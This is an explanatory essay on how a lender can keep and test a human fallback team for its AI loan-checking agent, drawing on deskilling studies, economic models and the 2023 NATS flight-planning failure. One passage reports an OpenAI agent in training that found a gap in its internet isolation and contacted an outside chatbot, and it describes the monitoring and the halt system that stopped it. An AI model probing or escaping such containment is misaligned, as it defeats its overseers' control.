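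Averages are misleading for rare, very long interruptions. Five separate one-day interruptions a year and one 50-day suspension every ten years both average five days a year, but customers and brokers may leave for good during the long suspension, and its later days cost more than the first. A lender that might not survive 50 days should not rely on the average, and a regulator may require a minimum level of service whatever the expected cost.

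### Why it can pay to wait before closing

The rule assumes the lender decides only once. In practice, the lender can keep the team now and dismiss it next year, but it can't easily rebuild a team it has dismissed.

Economists have studied this problem in mines, ships and factories. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) analyzes a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it. Since the firm cannot recover either cost, it will stay through some unprofitable periods in case conditions improve. A firm outside the market will also pass up a moderately profitable opportunity in case conditions get worse. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Robert Pindyck add the option of mothballing. A shipowner can lay up an idle ship, pay a small sum each year to maintain it, and return it to service for less than the price of a new one. The lender's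 team of ten similarly keeps its human process in reserve.

To see how the cost of rebuilding affects the decision, suppose the lender does not yet know how reliable its agent is. There is a 60 percent chance that the agent will be unavailable for 1 day a year and a 40 percent chance that it will be unavailable for 10. The team saves $150,000 for each day it covers. With an expected 4.6 days a year, it saves an average of $690,000 annually, which is less than the $800,000 it costs. Under the break-even rule, the lender should close the team.

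But suppose the lender would learn within a year which kind of agent it has. Keeping the team for that year costs a net $110,000 on average. If the lender closes the team now and the agent proves fragile, it will have to rebuild the team. Waiting is cheaper if 40 percent of the rebuilding cost exceeds $110,000, or in other words if rebuilding costs more than $275,000. That is $27,500 per checker, or about four months' pay. Recruiting and training someone to check loan files could easily cost more, and the lender would have no fallback while it rebuilt the team.

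By the same reasoning, two sensible lenders facing the same daily loss can make different choices. Suppose rebuilding a team costs $600,000, or $120,000 a year over five years. With 5 days lost and 60 percent of the loss averted, a lender that already has a team should keep it if the loss exceeds $267,000 a day, while a lender without one should build it only if the loss exceeds $307,000 a day. At $290,000 a day, the first lender should keep its team and the second should not build one.

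Waiting has value only if the lender learns something in the meantime. Suppose the fragile agent is suspended once every two years on average, for 20 days each time. If the suspensions come at random, about 61 percent of years will pass without one, so the lender will learn little from a quiet year. It could learn faster by testing the agent on difficult files and studying other lenders' suspensions. It should also set a date for the next decision, because waiting can otherwise become a permanent expense.

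### Two economic models from 2026

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats fallback skill as an investment that a firm makes by giving up current output. The model has two periods. In each, the AI either works or fails, and the firm chooses how much of the work to route through an employee who is less productive than the AI. If the AI works, output is *a* + *dh*(*s* − *a*), where *a* is the AI's output, *s* is the employee's output, *h* is the employee's share of the work and *d* is how strongly that share affects the result. If the AI fails, output is *s*.

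Suppose the AI completes 95 percent of tasks correctly and the employee 75 percent, with *d* at 0.5. Involving the employee in 40 percent of the work reduces output from 95 to 91 percent while the AI is running. In return, the employee learns, or at least forgets less, and so produces more in the next period if the AI fails.

In the model, a single firm whose employees cannot leave responds differently to two kinds of progress in AI. If the AI will fail less often in future, the firm invests less in its employees' skill because it will need that skill less often. If the AI will produce better work when it runs, the investment stays the same, because employees' skill matters only when the AI is off. The firm aims only for employees who are good enough to take over from the AI, and it gives the most practice to the least skilled, who gain the most from it and are paid less.

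When the AI fails less often, employees also need more involvement in the work to preserve their skill. Employees in the model learn partly by working alone when the AI is down, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice. At the learning and forgetting rates the paper uses in one illustration, an employee needs 57 percent involvement to keep the same level of skill if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time.

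The results change when employees can move to another firm. Some of the benefit of training then goes to the next employer, so firms have less reason to invest in it. But employees also prefer jobs that build their skills, so a firm may give more practice to its better people to attract and keep them.

The model supports the first term of the break-even rule, the expected days lost. It is less useful for setting headcount, because it assumes that employing each worker is always profitable and determines only how much work to give them. The finding about capability also depends on the amount of work staying fixed. If a faster agent brings the lender three times as many urgent files, each day without it costs more, and the fallback becomes more valuable. Gan and Gan reach a different result by assuming that human skill also helps to catch errors while an automated checker is working. A better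 checker then makes that skill less useful in daily operation, so an organization that minimizes its costs will keep less of it even if failures are as frequent as before.

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the bank Santander's AI laboratory, argue that ordinary cost comparisons leave out four risks of automating: losing knowledge that nobody has written down, becoming less able to recover from failures, conflicting with present or future regulation, and losing the trust of customers and staff. The first test in their protocol, which is applied to each job, is whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. An analyst then scores each risk from 0 to 1. A score of 0.70 or more for lost knowledge or weaker recovery means keeping the human role. The same score for regulation means the AI does the work under human supervision,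 and for trust it means a person decides with the AI's help. A job that passes every test can still end up under human supervision if the weighted average of its risks reaches 0.60.

The protocol is applied to four invented jobs. It automates invoice entry, keeps people in charge of sorting incidents and reviewing software architecture, and limits the AI to assisting in the coaching of managers. Automation would halve the cost of each job, so a comparison of costs alone would have favored automating all four.

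Another of their examples, a loan-approval job, is close to the lender's case. The job has no manual fallback and the bank can do without it for only 24 hours, but it scores 0.61 for the risk to recovery and passes that test. A British version fails on regulation, with a score of 0.85, so the bank would add a human supervisor. But a supervisor may be unable to do the work when the AI stops, as the lender's five approvers show, so the protocol could still leave a bank without a human fallback.

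The protocol's regulatory score includes the cost of bringing human review back if a law later requires it, which the paper calls "regulatory option value". This cost has little weight, however. In the British example, a reversal cost of €200,000 accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.85 score, and the job would have failed even without it.

Another measure covers jobs that an organization automates one at a time. The bank adds up the working time in a whole process and calculates the automated share. If that share is 80 percent or more, the bank gets a warning, unless regulation requires a person at some step. This could help the bank notice that it had closed five small human processes, each for good reasons, and could no longer make a loan without AI.

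Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by agreement within their laboratory and had no results yet from checking them against past automation decisions. They acknowledge that a firm could adjust these settings to justify a decision it had already made on cost. The protocol is more useful as a list of neglected costs than as a source of precise scores.

### The case for closing the human process

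There is a good case for dismissing all fifty checkers. If the lender expects to need people only one day a year, a team of ten that prevents 60 percent of the loss pays for itself only if a lost day costs more than $1.33 million, or $4,444 per urgent file. Few delays cost that much. The lender would also have to pay the team's $800,000 in salaries whether or not the agent failed, and could instead spend that money on making the agent less likely to fail.

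Standby jobs can also be bad jobs. Singh and colleagues expect mobile workers to leave jobs that build little skill, and the best checkers will find it easiest to leave. After three years, the lender might be paying full salaries to a team that could no longer do the work.

The strongest argument against keeping the human process is that people may be worse at the job than the AI. Singh and colleagues cite a review of experiments by Vaccaro and others, who found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI is the stronger. People can be the worse choice even during some AI failures. The lender's checkers are wrong on about 1.2 percent of files and its agent on 0.7 percent. If a fault raises the agent's error rate to 1 percent, leaving it running is still better than switching to the checkers, as long as its mistakes are no more serious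 than theirs. If the fault raises the rate to 3 percent, the checkers are the better choice. They are also better than nothing when the agent cannot run or a regulator has forbidden its use, because the alternative is then an unchecked file or a missed house purchase.

The manager is right about the 1,700 files that can wait, and the lender can close that part of the human process. The manager is also right about the urgent files if another method would clear them in time, or if an agency could supply competent checkers within a day. A new agent's record is too short to support the argument from reliability. One year without a suspension is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year, by the same arithmetic used for error-free files. If each suspension lasted a week, the lender would lose 15 working days a year, and a team of ten would pay for itself if each lost day cost about $89,000.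 Four years without a suspension would lower the upper limit to about four days a year, if the lender was still using much the same agent. The lender could move forty checkers to other work now and decide about the last ten when it has a longer record.

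## Keeping people able to do the work

The ten checkers the lender has kept are useful only if they can still judge a loan file without the agent. They learned to do this by checking 40 files a day, which the agent now does.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and other process industries, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators watched the instruments and stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that operators in this role lose the practice they need for stepping in, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may in effect have become an inexperienced one. Something is also probably wrong with the plant by the time the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

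Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so they retain little from classroom lessons without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills operators had learned under manual control, which later operators would never have. The lender will face the same problem when it hires its first checker who has never worked without the agent.

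Even a skilled person needs to know the current situation. Operators in manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the process was doing. A loan checker who returns after six months also has to catch up, for example by learning which employers have changed their payslips.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely handle a real problem. The model by Singh and colleagues described earlier has a similar implication.

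### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for decades, and researchers can test them in simulators. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations.

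Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in pilots who had kept flying, but with automation. They switched off different automated systems and tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but none practiced navigating without the flight computer.

The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and noticing failed instruments. Each pilot also flew two altitude assignments without the flight computer. In 5 of these 32 cases, they strayed by more than 300 feet, with an average error of 4,686 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks, so attentive supervision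 may preserve some skill. But the experiment was small, and the researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flight experience did. This seems to conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that handling skills last, but the two studies set different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation from the ideal path. A pilot who had become less precise could therefore still have done well in Casner's study.

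Checking a loan file is mostly remembering, comparing and noticing, so the skill probably fades more like navigation than like handling the controls. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review that found people lose skill faster at cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than at physical ones.

### The colonoscopy studies

The most widely discussed evidence on AI and skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months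 or so after.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of similar length. The endoscopists may have been busier, and their patients may have been different. The two centers with the highest detection rates beforehand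 also had the largest falls, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The results with the AI on are also hard to interpret. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any AI. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection rates both with and without it.

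van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the study, suggest that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues answered the letters by describing their work as hypothesis-generating and calling for rigorous trials.

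Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss in a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with AI, and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

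The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Doctors who expect to have the AI's help again soon may search less carefully without it, then recover the habit once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a decline, because the confidence interval for its experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors in that group also detected no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

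A three-year study described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) also found little sign of harm. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. But the endoscopists may have gained skill over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

These doctors all still did whole examinations. A loan checker whose agent does everything gets no such practice, so the pilots who stopped flying for four months may be a closer comparison.

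There is less evidence from offices. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied an accounting firm that lost the software it relied on and found that its staff no longer had the skill to do the work. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) cites the study to argue that human ability does not return by itself when an organization withdraws a system. The organization may lack skilled staff, and any who remain may no longer trust their own judgment. Few organizations publish what happens after they withdraw a system. Amazon dropped an experimental AI recruiting tool after several years, and Frimpong found no independently verified account of how the tool had affected recruiters' judgment.

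### Gan and Gan's model

Gan and Gan model an organization in which people and an automated tool look for the same kind of error. The organization decides how much manual practice and training to pay for, knowing that the tool will sometimes fail. Three quantities determine how well people cope when it does:

- **Capability** is people's ability to detect the error without the tool, beyond what someone without the relevant training could do.
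- The **survival rate** is the share of capability that remains after one period without practice or training.
- The **training lag** is the number of periods before newly started training begins to help.

They measure capability with signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people tell one kind of case from another. Its main measure is *d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases wrongly flagged). The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(95%) is 1.645. Someone who guesses scores zero. If the people and the tool contribute independent evidence, their contributions add up in the square of this score:

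*d′*² = baseline + human capability + the tool's contribution.

The next table gives simulated results for three organizations that differ only in the quality of their tool. The simulation's settings are invented. Each tool fails after working for a long time. People wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, and the baseline is 0.25.

| Tool | Tool's contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Errors caught while the tool works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
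|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best tool, *d′*² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so *d′* is 4.09. Subtracting 1.645 for the 5 percent false-alarm rate gives 2.445, which corresponds to a detection rate of 99.3 percent on the bell curve. When the tool fails, *d′*² drops to 0.73 and detection drops to 21.5 percent. People with no training for the task would catch about 13 percent.

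The organization with the best tool lets its people's skill fade because skill adds little while the tool works. By the same formula, raising human capability from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase detection from 99.3 to 99.9 percent with the best tool and from 53 to 87 percent with the weakest. The organization foresees the loss and accepts it, so this can happen even with careful managers. The result assumes that people and the tool are substitutes, which may not hold if the tool's output needs expert interpretation.

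The better tool still helps overall. Over a long period that includes failures, the organization with the best tool misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During failures, the organization with the best tool does worse, missing 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. This gap is widest when a failure begins and shrinks as the organization retrains.

The pattern of failures matters as well as their total length. In the simulation, the tool is unavailable 20 percent of the time, mostly in long spells. For the organization with the middle tool, a first unit of capability is worth 4.38 during a failure and 1.98 while the tool works. If failures came at random, it would be worth 2.46 at either time. Long failures therefore give an organization a strong reason to retrain once a failure has begun, but a weaker reason to do so beforehand.

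### How much skill to hold in reserve

Training that begins on the day the tool fails can't help with that day's decisions. Suppose people need a capability of 1, lose 10 percent of it each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. If they start at exactly 1, they have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, which are all less than they need. To still have 1 in the last of these periods, they must start with at least 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

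In general, an organization needs a starting capability equal to the required level divided by *q*^(*L* − 1), where *q* is the survival rate and *L* is the training lag. The table shows the starting capability for a required level of 1.

| Lost per period | Training helps after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 7 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
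| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 3.81 |

Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If a course due to finish one period into the failure will add 0.2, the starting requirement in the first example falls from 1.372 to about 1.15. The reserve can also be smaller if manual work during the failure keeps people in practice, as it may well for the lender's checkers. Resignations increase the reserve needed, because the organization loses all of a departing employee's skill at once.

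### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

The break-even rule in the previous section weights the losses from a suspension by how often the lender expects one. Gan and Gan contrast this with a guaranteed minimum, such as catching at least half of all errors whenever the tool fails. The two can give different results because a rare failure adds little to an expected cost, while the minimum applies however rare the failure is.

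In the simulation, guaranteeing 50 percent detection costs nothing extra with the two weaker tools, because the cheapest plan already achieves it. With the best tool, the guarantee adds about 15 percent to the organization's costs, but the organization could pay for it out of what that tool saves compared with the weaker ones.

With a guaranteed minimum, nobody has to estimate the chance of a rare event. A minimum also helps when others bear much of the harm from an organization's mistakes. With the middle tool, an organization that bears only 30 percent of that harm keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 when the tool fails. A lender is in a similar position if a wrongly approved loan ruins a customer but costs the lender little. However, the minimum can be wasteful if managers set it without considering what it protects.

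People can also catch more errors, without becoming more skilled, by being more suspicious. If the organization with the best tool lets false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent, it catches 50.6 percent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5 percent. Catching 90 percent requires a capability of 8.31 with 5 percent false alarms, but 4.26 with 20 percent. For the lender, the same change would wrongly send back about 60 urgent files a day instead of 15, if nearly all 300 are sound. That might be tolerable for a week if a second checker can quickly review the returned files, but each delay could cause a customer to lose a house.

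### Ways to practice

The most direct method is to keep some live work for people. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The lender's ten checkers could each spend one day a week checking 40 files, or 80 files a day across the team. These files could also serve as the lender's blind checks for silent degradation. Afterwards, each checker should find out whether the decision was right.

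Live work gives little practice with rare problems. If one file in 2,000 contains a forged payslip, a checker who handles 40 files a week will see one about once a year. The lender can provide more practice through simulation, using old files in a copy of its case-handling software. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, and that a realistic one was needed only to teach fast, accurate reactions. A loan checker rarely needs fast reactions, so old files should be realistic enough.

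A simulation can't include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The lender might give its checkers payslips in layouts they have never seen and ask them to work out the income from bank statements or by calling the employer. This matters because an unfamiliar kind of document may be the reason the agent stopped.

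Rotating staff through the work keeps people outside the standby team in practice too. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying more often. The lender could similarly bring each former checker back for a week every quarter. It should also share out the difficult files. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi warn in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) that a team can seem well coordinated while every hard case goes to the same specialist. If that person is on holiday when the agent stops, the others may be unable to handle those cases.

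New employees need to build the skill before they can maintain it. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but the trial did not establish that the improvement lasted without it. Good results with an agent are therefore weak evidence that a new checker is learning. Liu and colleagues recommend occasional tasks without AI to find out whether AI is speeding up learning or hiding a lack of skill.

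### Rules for reactor operators and airline pilots

American rules for nuclear reactor operators combine practice, testing and a supervised return to work. As Gan and Gan describe them, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, about a ninth of full-time hours, to keep an active license. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Every operator also takes an operating test and practices specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary.

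The rules require airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This is easy to verify, but pilots can meet the requirement with little practice in navigation and diagnosis, which the pilots in Casner's study had trouble with.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not well positioned to know how often they did so, and had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying manually. An organization that only recommends practice may have the same problem, so the lender should log every file that a checker completes without the agent.

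The lender could adapt the reactor rules as follows. The figures for loan checkers are only a starting point.

| | Reactor operators | Loan checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 400 files a quarter, without the agent |
| Rare events | Specified abnormal events every year | Forged payslips and unfamiliar layouts every quarter |
| Test | Operating test every year | Unaided test every six months |
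| Return after a lapse | 40 hours under supervision | 200 files, with a qualified colleague rechecking each decision |

At 12 minutes per file, the 200 supervised files also take 40 hours. Gan and Gan argue that an organization should base the minimum amount of practice on the detection it needs rather than on hours. If checkers who complete 400 files a quarter still fail the test, the lender should increase the number of files or change the kind of practice.

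### Measuring unaided detection

A useful test includes errors that the examiner already knows about. Live files contain too few, so the lender can plant mistakes, called seeded errors, to see whether the checkers catch them. It might take 200 old files that senior staff have thoroughly verified and plant an error in 100 of them, such as an altered payslip or an income that doesn't match the bank statements. The checkers then work through the files at normal speed without the agent. The test should run in a copy of the software so that no planted file can lead to a payment.

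The lender has to count false alarms as well as misses, because a checker who returns every file will catch every error. Suppose one checker catches 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly returns 5 of the 100 sound files, while another catches 90 and wrongly returns 20. The first has a *d′* of 0.84 + 1.645 = 2.49, and the second has 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The second checker catches more errors by being more suspicious, but is worse at telling sound files from faulty ones.

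A test of 200 files takes a checker a full week and is still imprecise. For checkers who catch half the errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, Gan and Gan put the standard error of *d′* at about 0.25. False alarms are rare and therefore hard to measure, so increasing the number of error-free files from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

The lender could instead give each of its ten checkers 20 files with errors and 20 without, which takes a day. A checker who catches 16 of the 20 errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent, so this test identifies only people who have fallen far behind. If the ten checkers together catch 80 percent of their 200 errors, the margin of error for the team is about 6 percentage points either way, provided their abilities are similar.

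Tests can show whether people are good enough now more easily than they can track a gradual decline. In the simulation, capability at the organization with the middle tool would fall by 0.37 in one period without practice or training, but the standard error of *d′*² in a 200-file test is about 0.8. Gan and Gan recommend testing at longer intervals, using more cases or combining several people's results. For example, if capability falls from 4.0 to 2.9 over three months without practice, the monthly survival rate is about 0.9, which the lender can use to calculate its reserve. The lender also needs a minimum amount of practice between tests, because they are too imprecise to detect small losses.

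The same files can reveal automation bias. The lender tests its people without the agent, the agent alone, and then the two together on fresh files. Suppose the people's *d′*² is 2.71 and the agent's is 6.25. Together they should reach 8.96, enough to catch 91 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If they catch only 80 percent, they do no better than the agent alone, and the people may be deferring to it or both may be missing the same errors. The comparison works best if the agent scores each file, since a pass or fail leaves out information that people could use. Retesting the agent alone on new files can also expose silent degradation.

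Seeding errors tests only whether people can find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. When the lender discovers a new kind in live work, such as the agent reading gross pay as take-home pay, it should add examples to the next test. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals report performance with and without AI separately. If the lender does the same, it can see a decline in what its people can do alone even when the combined result is good.

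## Rehearsing and carrying out a return to human work

The lender's ten checkers could each pass their unaided tests and still fail as a team when the agent stops. Somebody has to decide to stop it, and the checkers then have to leave their other jobs, log in, and know which of the day's 2,000 files to open first.

### Stopping an AI system and carrying on without it

OpenAI has built a system for stopping its own models during research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if Control Room itself goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

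Acting on a warning can take much longer than 35 seconds. The same article reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. If staff spent most of that time working out what had happened and whether to act, a faster switch would have made little difference.

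OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It could do this because research can be delayed. A hospital that stops an AI system still has patients to treat that morning, and a halt system doesn't help treat them. Good halt systems may even increase the need for a fallback, because an AI system that stops whenever its controls fail is safer but will also stop more often.

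### Processing flight plans by hand in August 2023

Britain's air traffic controllers lost their flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 and immediately had to continue without it. The system was conventional software, not AI, but it did work that people could no longer do as quickly. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened.

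The system belongs to the air traffic company NATS and turns airlines' flight plans into data for controllers. One plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, involved two places with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in France. NATS had asked for software that could handle such duplicates, but the supplier's programmers had left that feature out. The system shut itself down to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

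Staff could then enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with a typical 800 in a busy period. The control center at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans the software rejected. A second center, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but NATS had not trained the staff there to enter full plans.

The staff gave priority to aircraft already in the air, whose routes, speeds and heights kept changing, and held back flights that had not left. From 11:00 they allowed 360 flights an hour through British airspace. They cut this to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00 because the controllers' stored data was going out of date faster than people could correct it. Airlines also tend to change more flight plans during a disruption, which adds to the manual work. The lender's checkers could have a similar problem if customers keep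 phoning about late files.

Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure. But it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more people, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, to do 80 percent of the system's work by hand. They would cost £10.75 million a year. On cost alone, they would be worth hiring only if they prevented nearly all of the loss from a failure of this size at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also argued that so much manual entry would introduce more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The review panel agreed that manual work on this scale was not justified, but told NATS to look for smaller ways to keep more flights moving.

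Better organization might have shortened the failure at much lower cost. The engineer who could restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff waited more than three hours before calling a design expert and more than four before calling the software's manufacturer. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. No single person was in charge of the incident.

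Staff at airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin also had to check in passengers by hand in September 2025, when a cyberattack disabled their check-in software. The software, supplied by Collins Aerospace, was not AI either.

### Deciding to stop the agent

The lender needs written conditions for stopping the agent, and a named supervisor who can act on them without asking for approval. Deputies should cover every working hour. Technical staff can investigate the fault afterwards, but they should not be able to delay the halt.

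Some triggers are simple. The supervisor could start the manual process if the agent has returned no results for an hour. The supervisor should stop the agent at once if a regulator orders it, or if there is evidence that the agent has passed files without opening the payslips.

Triggers based on error rates need more care. Suppose the checkers' practice work gives the lender 400 blind checks a week. Under the 1 percent limit suggested earlier, the supervisor would have to stop the agent at five or more errors. An agent with its usual error rate of 0.7 percent would reach five errors by chance in about 15 percent of weeks. The lender would therefore stop a healthy agent seven or eight times a year, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the rule.

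Two thresholds would work better. The supervisor would have people check more files on the day the count reaches five errors, and would stop the agent at eight. An agent working normally would reach eight in less than 1 percent of weeks. An agent with the payslip fault described earlier, which adds errors on 2.5 percent of files, would reach eight in about 94 percent of weeks if the checks catch every error.

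Checkers should also be able to report a worry that fits no written trigger. If three of them notice the same odd decision in one morning, the supervisor should be able to act before the weekly figures arrive.

### The first day without the agent

After stopping the agent, the supervisor calls the ten checkers back from their other work. They need working accounts, a current manual, and a list of open files that they can read without the agent. The lender could export the list every hour and store it separately. During the flight-planning failure, the system's design made it hard to verify an engineer's login details, which contributed to the delay.

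The list should include the date by which each customer needs the money. If the agent normally decides which files are urgent, the lender will have no way to prioritize them when the agent is unavailable. Sorting 2,000 files by hand at one minute each would take 33 hours, or a full day's work for four of the ten checkers. The lender can avoid this by asking for the date on the application form.

Someone also has to find the work that the agent left half done. It may have emailed customers that morning to ask for missing payslips, and their replies will arrive in a mailbox that no employee normally reads. It may also have passed files whose loans the lender has not yet paid out. If the lender stopped the agent for making bad decisions, it should hold those payments until a person has checked the files.

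The lender then announces a reduced service. Urgent files will take one working day as usual, and others may take up to ten. Telling brokers this on the first morning should prevent some phone calls and give customers a chance to correct a wrong date. The lender could also limit new applications, as the air traffic staff limited flights. If it accepted only 1,000 files a day, including all the urgent ones, 3,000 would be waiting after five days instead of 8,000. But some customers would go to another lender, and others would apply later and add to the work then.

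For every file, the checker records the decision, the monthly income, the reason, the time and their own name. If the case-handling software still works, the checker can enter these details in the usual record. Otherwise, the checker uses a spreadsheet or paper forms with the same file numbers, so that staff can enter the decisions later.

### Who waits, and for how long

The ten checkers clear 400 of the 2,000 files that arrive each day, so 8,000 are waiting after five days. The order in which they check the files determines who is harmed.

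Suppose half of all files are simple and take 8 minutes each instead of the average 12. Suppose also that 15 percent of simple files are urgent, the same share as overall. The table compares three orders for working through the files over the five days.

| Order of work | Files checked | Files waiting | Urgent files waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,200 |
| Quickest first | 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,050 |
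| Urgent first | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

If the checkers took the oldest files first, they would spend all five days on the files from the first day. Most of the urgent ones they reached would already be late.

Taking the quickest files first clears the most files, so a manager who watches only the number waiting might choose it. But it puts customers with complicated finances, such as people who are self-employed or have several jobs, at the back of the queue.

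If the checkers take urgent files first and the dates are right, nobody loses a house purchase because of the suspension, but ordinary customers do all the waiting. The checkers also have time for another 100 files a day, and they could spend it on the oldest ordinary files.

They may need that time to correct the agent's past decisions instead. In the earlier example, the four weeks of misread payslips involved about 2,000 files with the new layout, half of them wrong. Rechecking them all at 100 a day would take 20 working days, so the checkers should start with loans that the lender has not yet paid out. The backlog of new files would reach 8,500 after five days, because nobody would be checking ordinary files.

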